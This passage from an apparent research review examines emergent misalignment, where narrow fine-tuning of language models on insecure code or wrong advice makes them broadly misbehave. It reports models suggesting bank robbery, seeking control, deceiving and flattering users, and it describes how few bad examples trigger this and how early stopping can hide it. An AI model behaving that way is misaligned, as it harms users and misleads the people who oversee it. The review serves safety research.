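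Even the misaligned model usually behaved normally. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset caused broad misalignment, but the matching correct datasets did not. When asked for ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and counterfeiting.

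The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of that training cannot fully explain it. It also appeared under reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the model already had a representation of broadly bad behaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

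### Why a broad rule can be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* and found that the broad solution is more efficient and more stable than one confined to the training subject. An efficient solution fits the data well with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps fitting the data when the weights are slightly disturbed. The researchers could still reach the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from its original answers.

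The diagonal linear networks described earlier show how a broad solution can be cheaper. As an invented example, suppose pretraining left a weight of 4 on a feature for harmful advice in general and 1 on a feature for harmful medical advice. Every fine-tuning example contains both features, so, as in the earlier shortcut example, their new weights must add up to 1 and the cheapest split is 0.8 for the general feature and 0.2 for the medical one. Under the penalty β²/|β_pre|, this costs

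0.8²/4 + 0.2²/1 = 0.20

On a question about money, only the general feature is active, but it still produces 80% of the harmful shift. If training also requires that answers outside medicine stay the same, the general weight has to be 0 and the medical weight 1. The penalty for this narrow solution is 1²/1 = 1, five times as large as without that requirement.

More bad medical examples do not change this split, but examples of good behaviour on other subjects do, and so does a KL penalty on those subjects. Real networks separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one less cleanly. Kaczér and colleagues compared several training methods meant to prevent emergent misalignment, including a KL penalty. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these methods fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one.

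### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the general feature inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations over pretraining text, which produced 2.1 million features. They compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the 1,000 whose activity increased most.

To find which of these features affected behaviour, they added each one's direction to the model's activations, a method called steering. The feature with the strongest effect responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Several other influential features responded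 to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset may change behaviour broadly by strengthening one of the characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining. Some of these characters are malicious, and a malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening it lowers the training loss on a dataset of such advice. But the character also has opinions about money, power and people, and the model would become more likely to express those too.

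The steering results are good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but they do not show that it explains all of emergent misalignment. Models trained on different bad datasets misbehaved in different ways. For example, those trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

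### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data. They took 822 user prompts that a malicious model could plausibly answer harmfully, and measured each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, but was close to zero for the original models. This effect is more local than if fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil persona, which should worsen its behaviour on every subject.

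These correlations come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so distance predicts any single answer less well than −0.73 suggests.

Telling some of the original models to act evil, without any fine-tuning, produced more harmful answers on average than fine-tuning on insecure code. Harm had no consistent relation with distance. It fell with distance in one model, rose in another, and was only weakly related to distance in the other two.

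The format of the data also affected how much misalignment it caused. Bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when Li and colleagues rewrote it as Python functions that return the same advice, and insecure code had a weaker effect when rewritten as advice. Across all the models and datasets they tested, changing the format cut misalignment by about half. The models apparently learned both how to misbehave and something about the contexts in which to do it.

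Some datasets misaligned models through different internal directions. In Olmo 3.1 32B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with that training reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while instead removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%.

These results count against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious persona mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. The persona would then explain what the misbehaviour looks like, and distance from the training data would help predict where it appears.

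### How much bad data it takes

The share of bad examples needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues fixed the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. A model can therefore pass a behavioural test after its internal activity has already changed. Because the total was fixed, the number of good examples fell as the number of bad ones rose, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

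The number of distinct examples can matter separately from the amount of training. When Betley and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, models trained repeatedly on 500 distinct insecure-code examples were less misaligned than models trained on 6,000.

A few hundred examples of bad advice can be enough to make a model misaligned. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced a slightly higher rate. Training on a random 1% had little effect, but with a batch size of 16, those 59 examples allowed only about four weight updates, and the learning rate took 10 updates to reach its full value.

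The small sets were repeated until the number of updates matched that of the full dataset, to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the number of training steps. The examples were also ranked by influence, an estimate of how much each one pushes the model towards misaligned answers. Repeating the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, while repeating the least influential 1% produced almost none. Extra steps therefore caused substantial misalignment only when the examples strongly favoured the broad rule.

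The same ranking made a large difference with 5% of the data. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which examples the researchers chose. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these properties explained only part of the ranking, and other models ranked the examples differently. Some of the effect comes from how well the model learned the narrow task. After training on the least influential 20% of examples, it gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the data.

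Further passes over the full data sometimes add little misalignment. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the average misalignment rate of Llama 3.1 8B across several tasks was 31.9% after one pass of ordinary fine-tuning and 33.5% after three. But *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that restricting certain internal features to prevent emergent misalignment worked for one pass, and that misalignment returned with further training.

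### Can developers stop before misalignment appears?

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment usually comes from training too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, separately, on secure code for comparison. Each run made a single pass through the data in about 40 steps, and they repeated it with a second random seed.

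Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B met this standard with both seeds. Three others met it with one seed. GPT-4o also became misaligned, as in the original study.

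The researchers then looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment and measured how much of the insecure-code task the model had learned by that point.

| Model | Task learned by the last safe step (of 40), first seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 96.6% (step 24) | 75.1% (step 12) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.3% (step 8) | 100% (step 8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant misalignment | 87.2% (step 28) |
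| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant misalignment | 100% (step 32) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant misalignment | 98.5% (step 36) |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Developers who can't save checkpoints could use a lower learning rate instead. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default preserved 97.7% of its task performance and shrank the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions from 2.38 points to 0.56.

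A checkpoint that shows no significant misalignment may still have some, since the persona feature changed before GPT-4o's test scores did. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the version fully trained on insecure code. Stopping early seems to have hidden some of Qwen3-235B's misalignment rather than prevented it.

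Early stopping also failed to prevent misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and none could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. The test sentences about safety and harm overlap with reckless medical advice, so some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour rather than a broad generalisation.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and the smaller Phi-4 on insecure code and several kinds of bad advice. They found no safe point at which to stop training. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell.

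They then asked whether changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training could teach the task without the misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using different schedules, including some that restarted the learning rate several times. If a schedule had found a narrower solution, its model would have had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than some other run. Among runs with lower loss, the largest advantage in alignment score was about 16 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions but only 1.5 to 2 points on a set of 320, so most of the apparent advantage was noise.

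### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the data. Zhang and colleagues tested schedules only on financial advice, which resembles the medical advice for which early stopping failed. The encouraging results come from insecure code, which has less in common with ordinary questions about people and values. According to Li and colleagues' account, code should therefore affect answers to such questions less.

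The studies also measured learning differently. Schreiber and Goldstein used the model's score on a coding test, while Zhang and colleagues used training loss. A model can reach its highest test score while the loss is still falling, because it keeps becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. Misalignment could therefore rise whenever the loss falls but still appear to start after the model has learned the task. A significance threshold would add to this impression by making a gradual rise look sudden.

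The role of model size is less clear. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after training on insecure code, and consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters. But Paulo and colleagues misaligned every model they trained on bad advice, including several with 1 to 3 billion parameters. If there is a size threshold, it probably applies to training on insecure code and not to emergent misalignment in general.

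In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets with the same settings and found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its behaviour changed. The most affected model had 14 billion parameters, and a recent one with 27 billion hardly changed. That 27-billion-parameter model has an unusual design in which LoRA leaves parts of most layers unchanged, which may have protected it. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test for a threshold at 200 billion.

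Their study shows how much the choice of questions matters. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, using 3,202 test items outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 40% of answers before fine-tuning and 52% afterwards, the shift is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2, a fifth of the way from its original rate to the worst possible rate of 100%.

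Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions in these models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Across all the fine-tuned models, answers to the eight questions were a good indicator of how much misalignment there was overall, but not of what kind. Among pairs of models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model is misaligned because they used different questions. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

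### Restoring good behaviour

Fine-tuning can remove broad misalignment as quickly as it creates it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure-code examples on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the insecure-code training had nothing to do with health.

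After longer training, the model repaired with good health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the broad behaviour and left more of the narrow habit in place. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a difference in answer length can distort such results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. In the first experiment, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model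 again.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. Their clearest result is that the lasting protection disappeared, since the model could still switch between good and bad behaviour. One possible reason is that the model had learned to associate long answers with safe advice and used length as a shortcut. They used only eight test questions, and most of the evidence comes from one model and one dataset.

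Answer length could have contributed to the repair with health advice, but it is a less likely explanation for the repair with secure code, where the good and bad examples answered the same kind of request. A fair test of how few examples restore good behaviour would use good and bad answers of the same length and format, then check whether the bad behaviour returns.

### How pretraining affects selectivity

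Whether fine-tuning stays narrow may depend on how the model learned its abilities. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two-layer transformers. The models saw strings of five letters and had to copy either the first or the last letter, depending on the preceding examples. In balanced pretraining, half of the sequences used each rule throughout. In imbalanced pretraining, 90% of the sequences used the last-letter rule at the start, and this share gradually fell to 50%.

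The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. The fine-tuning data contained 90% sequences from the task to be refused and 10% from the task to be kept. Models with imbalanced pretraining learned to refuse the right task and rarely refused the other, while models with balanced pretraining often refused both, especially early in fine-tuning. The result was the same whichever task the models had to refuse.

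The models' internal structure explains the difference. When the researchers disabled attention in the second layer of models with imbalanced pretraining, accuracy fell to 2% on first-letter copying but stayed at 99% on last-letter copying. In models with balanced pretraining, the same change reduced accuracy on both tasks to about half. Those models used one pathway for both tasks, and the refusal training acted on that pathway. A shared malicious persona could spread bad advice from one subject to others in a similar way.

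All 100 models with imbalanced pretraining learned both tasks, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced pretraining did. The comparison of refusals excludes the other 78. Imbalanced pretraining also included more last-letter examples overall, about two-thirds of the total, so the experiment changed the mix of examples as well as their order.

A second experiment varied the order of the pretraining data while keeping the overall mix about the same. The models learned to write short descriptions of people, some of which broke rules such as "Bob is always a builder". The share of rule-breaking sentences either stayed at 40% or rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining. All the models were then fine-tuned only on rule-following sentences. Afterwards, both groups followed the rules almost perfectly when they wrote freely. But when a prompt tested a rule, the models that had seen mostly rule-following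 sentences early on broke it less often, even though their pretraining had ended with 80% rule-breaking text. Researchers have not yet shown that the order of pretraining data has this effect in large language models, which learn many overlapping tasks at once.
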